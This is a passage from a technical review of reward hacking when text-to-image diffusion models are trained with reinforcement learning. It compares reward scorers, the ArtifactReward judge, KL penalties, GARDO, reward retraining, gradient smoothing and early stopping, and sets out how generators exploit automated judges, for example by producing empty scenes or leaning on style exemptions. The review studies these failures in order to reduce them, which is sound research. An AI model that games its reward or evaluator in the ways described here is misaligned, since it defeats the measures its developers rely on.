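Hong and colleagues tested nine scorers, including one of their own, on their 202 pairs of well-formed and malformed images. A scorer gets one point for each pair in which it rates the well-formed image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
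| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Scorers with similar accuracies would affect training differently. Random guessing would usually rank the sound image higher in 87 to 115 pairs, so HPS and DeQA can't be distinguished from guessing. The aesthetic score and MANIQA fall below that range. They slightly favour the malformed object on these images, so training on them could make such faults more common. The detector is seldom wrong, but it mostly gives no signal because it checks whether it can find a tennis racket, and a bent racket is still easy to find.

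Adding HPS to the detector would not help much. Suppose we used the detector for the 59 pairs where it gives the two images different scores, and HPS for the rest, with its usual accuracy. The combination would be correct on about 61% of pairs, which is lower than ImageReward alone.

### Building a reward for the missing fault

ArtifactReward, the last scorer in the table, is an instruction given to an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hong and colleagues did not retrain the model. They refined the instruction automatically, using about 200 images labelled as sound or malformed:

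1. They start with a plain question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts.
2. They run it on the labelled images and collect the wrong answers.
3. A language model looks at samples of these errors, suggests why the question failed and rewrites it.
4. They score every version against the labels and carry the best few into the next round.

One refined version tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to one:

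$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{no}}+p_{\text{yes}}}$$

If "no" is three times as probable as "yes", the image scores 0.75. Using the probability instead of the answer avoids most ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group with equal scores.

The 80% accuracy may be an overestimate, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the images used to refine the instruction. They also give no accuracy for the original question, so it is unclear how much the refinement helped.

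They then added ArtifactReward to five existing training set-ups, on two sizes of Janus-Pro. Each cell gives GPT-4o's grade on WISE without ArtifactReward, then with it:

| Other rewards | Realism, 1B | Beauty, 1B | Realism, 7B | Beauty, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.6115 → 0.5470 | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.6530 → 0.5815 |
| Detector | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.4395 → 0.5065 | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.5435 → 0.5465 |
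| ORM | 0.4750 → 0.5600 | 0.5060 → 0.5095 | 0.5800 → 0.6355 | 0.5975 → 0.5840 |
| HPS and detector | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.5960 → 0.5210 | 0.5697 → 0.6470 | 0.6755 → 0.5880 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.4945 → 0.5580 | 0.5675 → 0.5195 | 0.5925 → 0.6450 | 0.6730 → 0.6000 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, but beauty fell in every combination that included HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. On the small model, HPS with ArtifactReward reached 0.5760 for realism, and adding the detector as a third reward raised it only to 0.5765.

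The detector was the better reward to add for consistency with the prompt, however. HPS training had made the 7B model worse than its base on both realism and consistency. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above the base model's level but left consistency at 0.4255, below the base model's 0.4340. Adding the detector instead raised both above the base model, realism to 0.5697 and consistency to 0.4780. Each added reward mainly improved what it measures, so the best one to add depends on which fault the main reward causes.

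The choice of judge may also explain part of the realism gains. GPT-4o's realism grade and ArtifactReward both depend on a vision-language model's assessment of what looks real, so they may share errors. A second benchmark, which uses fine-tuned models as judges, gave less consistent results. Its score for perceptual quality rose from 0.4240 to 0.4464 with HPS on the small model but fell from 0.4615 to 0.4558 with HPS and the detector on the large model. None of these results comes from a diffusion model.

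### Could a generator exploit ArtifactReward?

A model could probably exploit the refined instruction. The instruction does not include the user's prompt, so a picture of an empty wall should score well because it contains nothing that could be malformed. It also exempts artistic styles, so a strange hand in a loose cartoon may pass as intentional. The other rewards used in training would penalise some of these images. Hong and colleagues report benchmark grades for their trained models but do not test longer runs, so these exploits are predictions.

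The nearest evidence comes from the exploit detectors that Ban and colleagues used on FLUX.2-dev. With PickScore as the preference reward, adding the detectors' scores to the reward cut the win rate over the base model from 58.1% to 41.9%. Using the detectors as a veto instead made little difference.

ArtifactReward is used in training as an extra reward, an approach that worked badly here. But it gives a graded score for a broad class of faults, whereas Ban and colleagues' detectors make narrow checks that a generator can easily learn to pass. Nobody has tried ArtifactReward as a veto. Since it needs only about 200 labelled images, a developer could also refine its instruction again whenever a new fault appeared.

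### How much does a reward's reliability matter?

Ban and colleagues also ran the best-controlled test of this question. They used three rewards throughout and varied only the amount of data used to train one of them, the preference reward. When that reward was trained on about 10,000 human votes, the resulting generator won 53.7% of comparisons with the base model. The win rate was 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full set of more than five million. Each figure comes from one run, and a difference of two or three points could be chance. Still, improving one reward added about ten points while the number of rewards stayed the same.

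Ba and colleagues distinguish more broadly between strong and weak rewards, based on how accurately they predict human preferences, and argue that weak rewards are more prone to hacking. They class CLIP (60.30% accuracy) and HPS (72.88%) as weak, and ICT (87.58%) and HP (88.47%) as strong.

These figures come from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The two papers have the same lead author, and the earlier one introduced ICT, HP and Pick-High, one of the two test sets. That matters because the researchers decided by design which image counts as best. Each prompt has three images. Two come from Pick-a-Pic, where a user chose one and rejected the other. The third, which the researchers count as the best, was generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large after a language model added detail to the prompt.

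| Reward | Chosen over rejected | Third over chosen | Third over rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.29% | 52.80% | 63.79% | 60.30% |
| HPS v2 | 66.98% | 71.63% | 80.04% | 72.88% |
| PickScore | 74.80% | 75.37% | 86.94% | 79.04% |
| ICT | 64.65% | 100% | 100% | 87.58% |
| HP | 64.97% | 100% | 100% | 88.47% |

Only the first column tests the rewards against human choices. There, ICT and HP are slightly less accurate than HPS and barely better than CLIP. They score perfectly in the next two columns because they were trained to rank the third image highest, which they might do just by recognising the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. If Ba and colleagues had sorted their four rewards by human choices alone, HPS would have been the strongest.

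There was a reason to favour the third image. CLIP compares an image with its prompt, so details that the prompt doesn't mention can lower the score. When the researchers expanded the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the images' aesthetic score rose from 6.555 to 6.780 while their CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326. ICT's training labels avoid this penalty by capping the CLIP similarity:

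$$C(I,P)=\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{CLIP}(I,P)}{\theta},\,1\right)$$

where $I$ is the image, $P$ the prompt and $\theta$ a threshold. Once an image matches its prompt well enough, extra detail costs nothing. HP looks only at the image and ignores the prompt altogether. A penalty on unmentioned detail would make CLIP a poor partner for GenEval or OCR, because training on either of those already tends to remove the background.

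How well a reward trains a generator is better evidence of its strength than its accuracy on pairs. In the 2025 experiments, ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the HP-trained model to the base model in 70.9% of cases and to a PickScore-trained model in 61.7%. But PickScore was far more accurate than HP at predicting human choices, perhaps partly because it was trained on data from the same collection. Training on CLIP alone collapsed, and the GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. It is therefore fair to call CLIP weak, but the accuracy figures do not justify placing HPS below HP. All these runs used reward backpropagation, so the rewards might rank differently under a policy gradient.

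### Removing rewards that collapse

If a bad reward can spoil a mix, removing it should help. *Strong Reward Only*, an earlier presentation of Ba and colleagues' method, argues that using several rewards does not prevent hacking on its own and that success depends on how reliable the rewards are. The full method removes a bad reward whenever its vision-language judge finds damage, and it removed HPS and then CLIP for this reason.

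Ba and colleagues tested versions of the method with and without this step. The table adds one of their ordinary weighted sums for comparison:

| Version | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Precomputed targets, all four rewards kept | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| Precomputed targets, with removal | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
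| Full method, with removal and updated targets | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

Removing two of the four rewards from training doubled the share of images that beat the base model on all four. But the weighted sum, which kept all four rewards throughout, had already reached 13.42%, with fewer images that were worse than the base model on all four. On these measures, removal mostly made up for a loss that the precomputed targets had caused.

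The test also doesn't isolate the effect of dropping a reward, because the system returns to an earlier checkpoint each time it drops one. Some of the benefit may come from undoing the latest training, as it would with early stopping. A run that used only ICT and HP from the start, with the same targets, would show how much the removal itself contributes, but Ba and colleagues do not report one.

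Training on strong rewards can collapse too. According to the judge's instructions, training on HP produces edge artifacts and oversaturated colour transitions, and training on ICT produces overly smooth pictures that lack depth. Neither had visibly failed by step 800 in the one logged run, so they may take longer to fail.

### Rewards that overlap

Combining two accurate rewards may add little if they make the same mistakes, because averaging helps most when errors differ. *ReNO* notes that HPS v2 and PickScore use the same size of CLIP network, ViT-H/14. ICT and HP also start from CLIP. All four rewards in Ba and colleagues' mix are therefore CLIP or models built from it, which may be one reason why combining them helped so little.

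Ban and colleagues' experiments on FLUX.2-dev allow a comparison between related and unrelated partners for PickScore. The checklist here is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether the image contains what the prompt requested. The figures are win rates over the base model:

| Rewards in training | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Checklist | 36.6% | 36.7% |
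| PickScore and checklist | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP score, with GenEval and OCR in some stages | 29.0% | 39.6% |

The checklist did poorly as the only reward but helped when combined with another, at least according to Gemini. Both judges rated the five-reward recipe much worse than PickScore alone. The recipe trains on only PickScore, HPS v2 and the CLIP score for its first 30 steps, and the table reports the best of five checkpoints, the earliest from step 30. The model trained on only those three related rewards therefore won at most 29.0% of Gemini's comparisons, so the later addition of GenEval and OCR doesn't explain the poor result.

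Ban and colleagues attribute PickScore's weakness to its being a single preference score, which lets a gain in beauty compensate for missing content. During PickScore training, the images followed their prompts less and less closely. The same explanation would apply to HPS v2, so adding a second preference reward would leave much the same problem, whereas a checklist penalises missing content directly. But the CLIP score may have caused the harm, rather than the overlap between the preference rewards, and the five-reward recipe also combines its rewards differently. Each set-up was run with only one random seed.

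Adding an unrelated reward can introduce a new exploit. For example, one prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on a preference reward and the checklist added a solid wooden horse on the table, and a solid toy makes it easier to answer "yes" to a question about toys.

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, come closest to a direct test of overlap. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and compared several mixes. A checklist with one preference reward gave a better balance of prompt-following and beauty than an ensemble of four preference rewards, on both generators. On FLUX.1-dev, the two rewards also seemed to help each other:

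| Rewards in training | Change in checklist score | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | −1.1% | rose |
| Checklist | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| PickScore and checklist | +10.5% | +3.5% |

The joint run scored better on the checklist than the run trained only on the checklist. But the joint run also normalises each reward separately, which can improve results whatever the rewards are. Its advantage over the four-reward ensemble may therefore not come only from which reward was paired with the checklist.

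*ReNO* gives some older evidence from a different setting. It leaves the generator unchanged and searches for starting noise that leads to a high-scoring image. With SD-Turbo, ImageReward alone raised a benchmark score for correct colours from 0.551 to 0.772. Adding PickScore, HPS v2 and the CLIP score raised it only to 0.783, but the aesthetic score, which had fallen slightly with ImageReward alone, rose slightly with all four. A BLIP model scores the colour benchmark, and ImageReward is built on BLIP, so the comparison probably favours ImageReward.

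No one seems to have directly tested whether the choice of rewards matters for diffusion models. To do so, researchers would train two copies of one generator, one on GenEval and HPS and the other on PickScore and HPS, with the same method, normalisation and number of scored images. GenEval could not be the measure of success, because only the first pair includes an object counter. People would have to judge the images, or the researchers would need a metric unrelated to all three rewards.

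## How does joint training compare with other remedies?

A KL penalty can keep image quality close to the base model's while GenEval rises to 95%. The best published joint run reached almost the same GenEval score with image quality well above the base model's, but no study has compared the two methods under equal conditions. Other remedies change the reward itself, and most could be combined with joint training.

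### Does the KL penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the penalty. On GenEval, both models reached 95%, but only the unpenalised one lost much quality. In the text-rendering runs, the penalised model scored 92% on OCR and the unpenalised one 93%, but the penalised model lost almost no quality. Its DeQA score was 4.06, compared with 4.07 for the base model and 3.66 for the unpenalised one. Its ImageReward score was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the base model and 0.58 for the unpenalised one.

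They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Stopping an unpenalised run early preserves quality but gives up reward, whereas the penalised runs kept both. The penalised runs took longer to train, however, and some prompts still occasionally led to hacking.

Liang and colleagues disagree, because their penalised and unpenalised runs produced images with similar shortcuts when they reached similar rewards. They do not report the penalty's strength or any quality scores for this comparison, so the evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim is stronger. But both findings could be right, because the penalty works better against some kinds of damage than others.

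He and colleagues use a standard result to explain what the penalty does. If training continued until the penalised objective could not improve any further, the probability of an image $x$ would be

$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its probability under the base model, $\tilde R(x)$ is its proxy reward and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If image $a$ scores $\Delta$ higher than image $b$, the constant cancels and their ratio becomes

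$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=e^{\Delta/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Suppose an exploit scores 1.0 and a good image 0.8, and the base model makes the exploit one hundredth as often. The reward difference of 0.2 then has these effects:

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{0.2/\beta}$ | Exploit's share of the two after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 35% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 60% |
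| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.5% |

A small change in $\beta$ can therefore decide whether the exploit stays rare or takes over.

If two images have the same reward, however, the factor is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model. Penalised training therefore gives no incentive to lose varied backgrounds that don't affect the object detector. Without the penalty, such properties can drift. The penalised optimum is also the closest to the base model of all models with the same average reward, since a closer one would do better on the penalised objective.

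The penalty should therefore work well against damage that does not help the reward, but poorly against shortcuts that raise it a lot. Liu and colleagues' unpenalised runs may have suffered mainly from such damage, and Liang and colleagues' runs mainly from such shortcuts. The difference between their GenEval rewards fits this explanation. A shortcut that turns a near miss into a pass might gain 1 under Liang and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule but only 0.2 under Liu and colleagues' partial credit. Before any normalisation, making the gain five times larger has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five.

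Liang and colleagues also switched off classifier-free guidance. If their reference model was unguided too, its images were poor, and the penalty pulled the generator towards them.

The same $\beta$ can also have different effects in different studies. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation $\sigma$ but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty's strength relative to the original reward is roughly $\beta\sigma$. The penalty therefore weakens as the scores within a group converge. With $\beta=0.04$, its relative strength drops from 0.01 when $\sigma$ is 0.25 to 0.002 when $\sigma$ is 0.05. By the formula above, even 0.01 would not stop the exploit in the example if training ran to its optimum. Liu and colleagues' penalty may have worked partly because their training ended well before that point.

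### A longer run with the penalty

He and colleagues provide a useful test of the delay explanation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, Zheng and colleagues' method, and continued one penalised run for three times as long:

| Training run | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
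| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 11.78 |
| $\beta=0.04$ | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 13.87 |
| $\beta=0.04$ | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 13.70 |

Between steps 400 and 1,200, GenEval rose and every other score in the table fell, as one would expect if the penalty only delays hacking. But the penalised model's HPSv3 score was still above the base model's at a GenEval score of 0.90, while the unpenalised model's had dropped to 5.66 at 0.94. The four-point difference in GenEval probably doesn't account for all of that gap. The penalty protected some qualities much better than others, and the aesthetic score and diversity still ended well below the base model's.

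Zhu and colleagues' centred reward distillation adapts the penalty during training. It is weaker while the reward is low, which speeds up early learning, and stronger once the reward is high and shortcuts are more likely. In ordinary GRPO, the penalty's effective strength tends to change in the opposite direction as scores converge. The method's name comes from a rearrangement of the formula for the optimum:

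$$\tilde R(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every image made from one prompt, so subtracting the prompt's average reward removes it. The generator can then learn directly from the centred rewards. The published results use one reward at a time, but that reward could be a weighted sum of several.

### Penalising only suspicious images

At equal numbers of steps, the ordinary penalty seems to lower the target score considerably. In He and colleagues' GRPO runs on GenEval, a penalty with $\beta=0.01$ kept HPSv3 at 10.17, above the base model's 9.70. But after 2,000 steps the model reached only 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 without the penalty. This run left out the division by the standard deviation, so its penalty did not weaken as the scores converged. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the penalty was about as strong as Liu and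 colleagues' penalty with $\beta=0.04$, and at lower standard deviations it was stronger.

GARDO, He and colleagues' own method, aims to keep the protection without the slowdown. It uses extra rewards to detect suspicious images, whereas joint training uses them as objectives. For each image, it computes the share of other images in the batch that score lower on the training reward, $w(\tilde R)$, and the same share for two auxiliary rewards, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. The image's uncertainty is

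$$U=w(\tilde R)-\tfrac12\big(w(\hat R_1)+w(\hat R_2)\big)$$

Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on OCR but 20% on the aesthetic score and 10% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is $0.95-0.15=0.80$, and it probably has legible text but is otherwise poor. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% has an uncertainty of 0.10. Using win rates also makes rewards with different scales comparable.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the 10% or so of images with the highest uncertainty. It also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 steps at the latest. To encourage diversity, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. These distances are usually well below 1, so a good image counts for much less if it closely resembles another.

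| Training run | Steps | Training reward | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, $\beta=0.01$ on all images | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO without diversity | 2,000 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |
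| OCR, $\beta=0.01$ on all images | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| OCR, GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 5.02 | 0.87 | 21.03 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run's GenEval score of 0.95 and avoided about 86% of that run's loss in HPSv3. Its HPSv3 score was still below the base model's, so some damage probably remained. Without the diversity term, GARDO's HPSv3 score was 8.61, so that term accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement over the unpenalised run. The rest came from the selective penalty and the updated reference model.

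Because GARDO replaces the reference model during training, it limits how fast the generator can move away from the base model, but not how far it can eventually go. If each stage of training reached its optimum, the model after $n$ stages would be the one in the formula above with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$, and a run of 2,000 steps has about 20 stages or more. The longer OCR run is consistent with this, since its OCR score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between steps 600 and 1,400 while the four other scores in the table all fell slightly.

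The rule for adjusting the 10% is also questionable. GARDO penalises more images when the batch's average uncertainty is higher than at any time in a recent window, and fewer when it is lower. But if no images tie, the average win rate is the same for every reward, so the average uncertainty is zero. It changes only when images tie on one of the rewards, and ties are a poor indicator of hacking.

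GARDO also depends on its extra scorers to detect the damage. Neither the aesthetic score nor ImageReward reliably detected malformed objects in Hong and colleagues' test, so GARDO would probably miss many of them. Joint training with the same two scorers would have the same weakness.

He and colleagues compared GARDO with joint training, but they published only the OCR curves, which measure speed. A training run can combine the two methods by using a weighted sum as the reward and different scorers to detect suspicious images.

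### Preserving quality or improving it

Several of these models reached similar GenEval scores from the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so a rough comparison is possible. Each cell gives the base model's score as measured in that study, then the trained model's:

| Remedy | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, with GRPO | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.39 → 5.25 | 0.87 → 1.03 | 22.34 → 22.37 |
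| GARDO, with GRPO | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.07 → 5.09 | 0.83 → 0.95 | 22.40 → 22.34 |
| GARDO, with DiffusionNFT | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.07 → 5.23 | 0.83 → 1.10 | 22.40 → 22.59 |
| Weighted sum of five rewards, with DiffusionNFT | 0.63 → 0.92 | 5.36 → 6.15 | 0.85 → 1.16 | 22.34 → 21.53 |
| MARBLE, five rewards | 0.63 → 0.94 | 5.36 → 6.59 | 0.85 → 1.53 | 22.34 → 22.83 |

The KL penalty and GARDO kept quality near the base model's level, with some gain in ImageReward, which also measures how well an image fits its prompt. MARBLE raised all three scores by more. A preference reward provides information about which changes people like, whereas a penalty can only limit how much the generator changes. But the plain weighted sum lowered PickScore, so joint training can also do worse than a penalty.

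This comparison is biased towards joint training in two ways. Both joint runs trained on PickScore and other preference rewards, which probably share errors with ImageReward. The table also omits diversity, which GARDO increased in the GRPO run and Zhao and colleagues did not report for MARBLE. MARBLE also includes a KL penalty, so its results reflect the combined effect of joint training and the penalty.

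### Retraining the reward against reference images

A frozen reward model makes the same mistakes throughout training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* updates it during the run, using a method similar to a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward. For each prompt, they made eight reference images with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. Whenever the trained model's images scored higher on average than the references, they took this as a sign of hacking and adjusted the last two layers of PickScore's image network to minimise

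$$-\mathbb E_{x_r}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big]-\mathbb E_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1-R_\phi(x_g)\big)\big]$$

where $x_r$ is a reference image, $x_g$ a generated one and $R_\phi$ the reward model. This raises the scores of the references and lowers those of the generated images, so a shortcut stops paying once the reward model has learned to recognise it.

The new method's final PickScore was 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82. Twelve evaluators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of cases. Because the rewards were nearly equal, weaker optimisation does not explain this preference. But training with PickScore still tended to lower image quality relative to the base model.

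Retraining does not work for a rule-based reward such as OCR. There, the researchers used joint training instead:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{OCR}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_g,x_r)$$

The second term is the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image. This run and ordinary Flow-GRPO both reached 0.91 on OCR, and the evaluators preferred the joint model's aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons. This result is some of the best evidence that an auxiliary reward can reduce damage at an equal main score. But the auxiliary reward also trained the model to imitate a better generator. Comparing an image with a finished image for the same prompt gives far more guidance than a general preference score, so HPS or the aesthetic score might not have the same effect.

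The same study compared its method with a KL penalty and with a joint run on PickScore and OCR:

| Method | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Joint training on PickScore and OCR | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Methods using reference images | 22.78 | 0.91 |

The base model's PickScore is 21.70, so the joint run improved only the lettering. The researchers say joint training can also reduce hacking, but the reward weights are hard to balance. The comparison is uneven because the last row combines two separately trained models, while the joint run had to learn both tasks at once. The KL result also depends on the penalty's strength, which the paper does not give.

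In another experiment, the researchers replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and trained a small classifier on its features to distinguish reference images from generated ones. Training on this reward raised OCR from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, and evaluators preferred the images' aesthetics to the base model's in 72.4% of comparisons. These gains are broad but much smaller than those from training directly on OCR or GenEval, so this kind of reward might work best as an auxiliary one.

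The main drawbacks are having to make the references and train the reward model during the run. The references also limit what the generator can learn. If they share a recognisable style or fault, the reward model can learn to prefer it. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used anime references to train the generator to draw in an anime style.

### Smoothing the reward's gradient

Kim and Sim found that reward hacking goes along with scores that depend on fine details of an image. Their remedy, RSA-FT, trains on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image instead of the image's own score:

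$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho}r(x+\delta)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image and $\rho$ is its maximum size. The approximation takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Suppose one image scores 0.90 but drops to 0.50 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.80 and drops only to 0.75. Ordinary training favours the first image, while RSA-FT favours the second. RSA-FT also makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights before computing each update.

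Kim and Sim tested this on four methods that backpropagate through the reward, with HPS v2 as the only training reward. One of them, AlignProp, gave the largest improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore, while RSA-FT raised all three scores. Weaker optimisation cannot explain this advantage, because RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1, a close relative of the training reward, more than training without smoothing did. The benefit was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3. With ReFL, another of the four methods, RSA-FT raised PickScore from 22.38 to 22.51, barely above the base model's 22.45. A study with 17 annotators also favoured RSA-FT, though Kim and Sim consider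 it too small to be conclusive.

RSA-FT does not require retraining the reward model, but it computes extra gradients for every update. In its current form, it also needs a differentiable reward, which excludes object counters and text readers. It would probably do little about missing backgrounds or oversized letters, since images with these flaws keep their high scores when a few pixels change. Joint training can penalise such large flaws, so the two methods could complement each other. Kim and Sim suggest using RSA-FT with several rewards or with policy gradients, but tested neither.

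### Reward models for stronger generators

Another approach is to train the reward model on images closer to those it will score. *HPSv3++* (2026) points out that HPSv3 was trained mostly on images from older generators and distinguishes between images less well as reinforcement learning proceeds. In one run, the standard deviation of its scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

The researchers collected 212,000 new human comparisons of images from Qwen-Image. In each one, a person compared two images from the same generator, as in GRPO, on either how well they follow the prompt or how good they look. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then added unlabelled images from four generators and several stages of reinforcement learning. The final reward model also takes the training stage as an input.

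HPSv3++ reached 86.7% accuracy on HPSv3's own test data, up from 76.9%. The researchers then trained Qwen-Image twice with Flow-GRPO, changing only the reward model. Twelve annotators compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the model trained with HPSv3++ in 77.5% of cases. This shows that a better reward can produce better images, but without a comparison with the base model, we cannot tell whether either run was free of hacking.

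The researchers also emphasise that the new model's scores spread further apart during training, with the standard deviation rising from 1.23 to 2.67. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because part of the training directly rewards a wider spread. The spread also has no effect of its own in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so any benefit has to come from ranking the images more accurately.

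Collecting new comparisons is expensive, and developers may have to repeat it as generators improve. The paper's main experiments do not include joint training, but HPSv3++ could replace an older preference reward in a mix, just as developers can add ArtifactReward to cover malformed objects. A mix would still need an object counter or text reader if exact counts or spelling matter.

### Stopping early

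Liang and colleagues recommend early stopping even with joint training, because the model can still come to rely on shortcuts in long runs. Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and a measure of quality that training did not optimise, and it can be combined with every other remedy. Ba and colleagues' method includes a version of it, returning to an earlier checkpoint when a judge finds damage.

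The main limitation of checkpoint selection is that it can only choose among models that training has already produced. If backgrounds disappear before the lettering becomes reliable, no checkpoint has both. Training with a KL penalty or a second reward can produce models that an ordinary run never reaches, which is why Liu and colleagues' penalised models could combine a high reward with good images.

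The best point to stop training also depends on the intended use. In GARDO's OCR run, training from step 600 to step 1,400 raised text accuracy by four points and lowered HPSv3 by 0.24. That trade might be acceptable for shop signs but not for illustrations.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score can also favor one whose score is too high because of errors in the metric. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the metric measures each with an independent, normally distributed error, the highest score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error. Developers should therefore test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, preferably with human judges.
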